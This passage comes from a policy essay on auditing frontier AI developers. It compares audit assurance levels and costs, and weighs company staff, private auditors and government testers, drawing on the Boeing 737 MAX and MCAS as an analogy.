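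What an audit can detect depends on how deep it goes. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and give rough estimates of their cost:

| Level | Estimated cost | What it can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Claims about a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| 2 | $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
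| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Very difficult |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a determined, well-funded company | No |

These sums are small for a company that spends over $100 million on training one model, so cost is a weak excuse for avoiding audits. The limits of Level 2 are more worrying, because auditors at that level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they could miss a long-running effort to conceal something. An audit that met the near-term goal might well miss a decision like the one Boeing's staff made to play down MCAS.

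Brundage founded a nonprofit institute in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*), so the paper is partly an advocate's case. It is candid about current practice, though, and its recommendation that auditors examine whole organisations as well as individual models fits the MAX closely. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the reasons for this recommendation on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. An assessor who tested only the MCAS software would have passed it, but examining Boeing's decisions might have revealed the engineers' concerns.

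### Company staff, private auditors or government testers

A government that wanted frontier models assessed could give public duties to the developers' own employees, require developers to pay private auditors, or do the testing itself. These arrangements have different weaknesses.

| | Developer's staff acting for the state | Private auditors paid by developers | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
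| Closest example | Unit members at Boeing | The auditors Illinois will require from 2028 | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Knowledge of the model | Best, from daily work | Depends on access and on staff hired from a small field | Depends on access, pay and recruitment |
| Main source of pressure | Managers who control their pay and careers | Clients who can hire someone else next year | Ministers and senior officials |
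| What is needed to make an objection count | An authority that can refuse approval | A law that obliges someone to act on a bad audit | A legal power to delay or withdraw the model |

Company staff would notice the most. They see failed experiments and internal arguments that no visitor would know to ask about, and one of Boeing's representatives identified the danger in MCAS. But their independence depends on an authority that chooses them, talks to them regularly and can dismiss them from the role. No AI authority has the experience to do this yet, and even the FAA, with decades of experience, supervised Boeing's staff badly.

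Private auditors don't work for the developer they audit, which removes the most direct pressure on them, but they still have an interest in pleasing a client. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, and recommend that no single client supply a large share of an auditor's income. That is hard to arrange in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers. Salvador similarly objects that so few companies could not support a competitive market of private regulators, and adds that small firms might not keep the developers' valuable secrets safe.

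One remedy would be for the authority to choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. The FDA already charges companies for its reviews, and these fees supply slightly more than half of its budget for medical product safety. An auditor assigned by the authority would have less reason to fear losing the next contract. It might still depend on the developer's goodwill for prompt answers, unless the law required them.

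Government testers have no client to please, and they can see classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm may be unable to see. But politics can affect their judgement. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and a government that wants its companies to outpace foreign rivals may not welcome a finding that delays those companies.

The MAX suggests dividing the work according to what each group can see. Government testers would handle the most dangerous abilities and anything new, because a mistake there could be irreversible and nobody has a routine method to delegate. Private auditors would check whether a company protects its models and follows its own procedures, which resembles what auditors already do elsewhere. Developers' employees would keep running most of the tests but would have to report certain results directly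 to the authority. These employees should not make findings on the authority's behalf until it has assessed enough models itself to recognise a bad finding.
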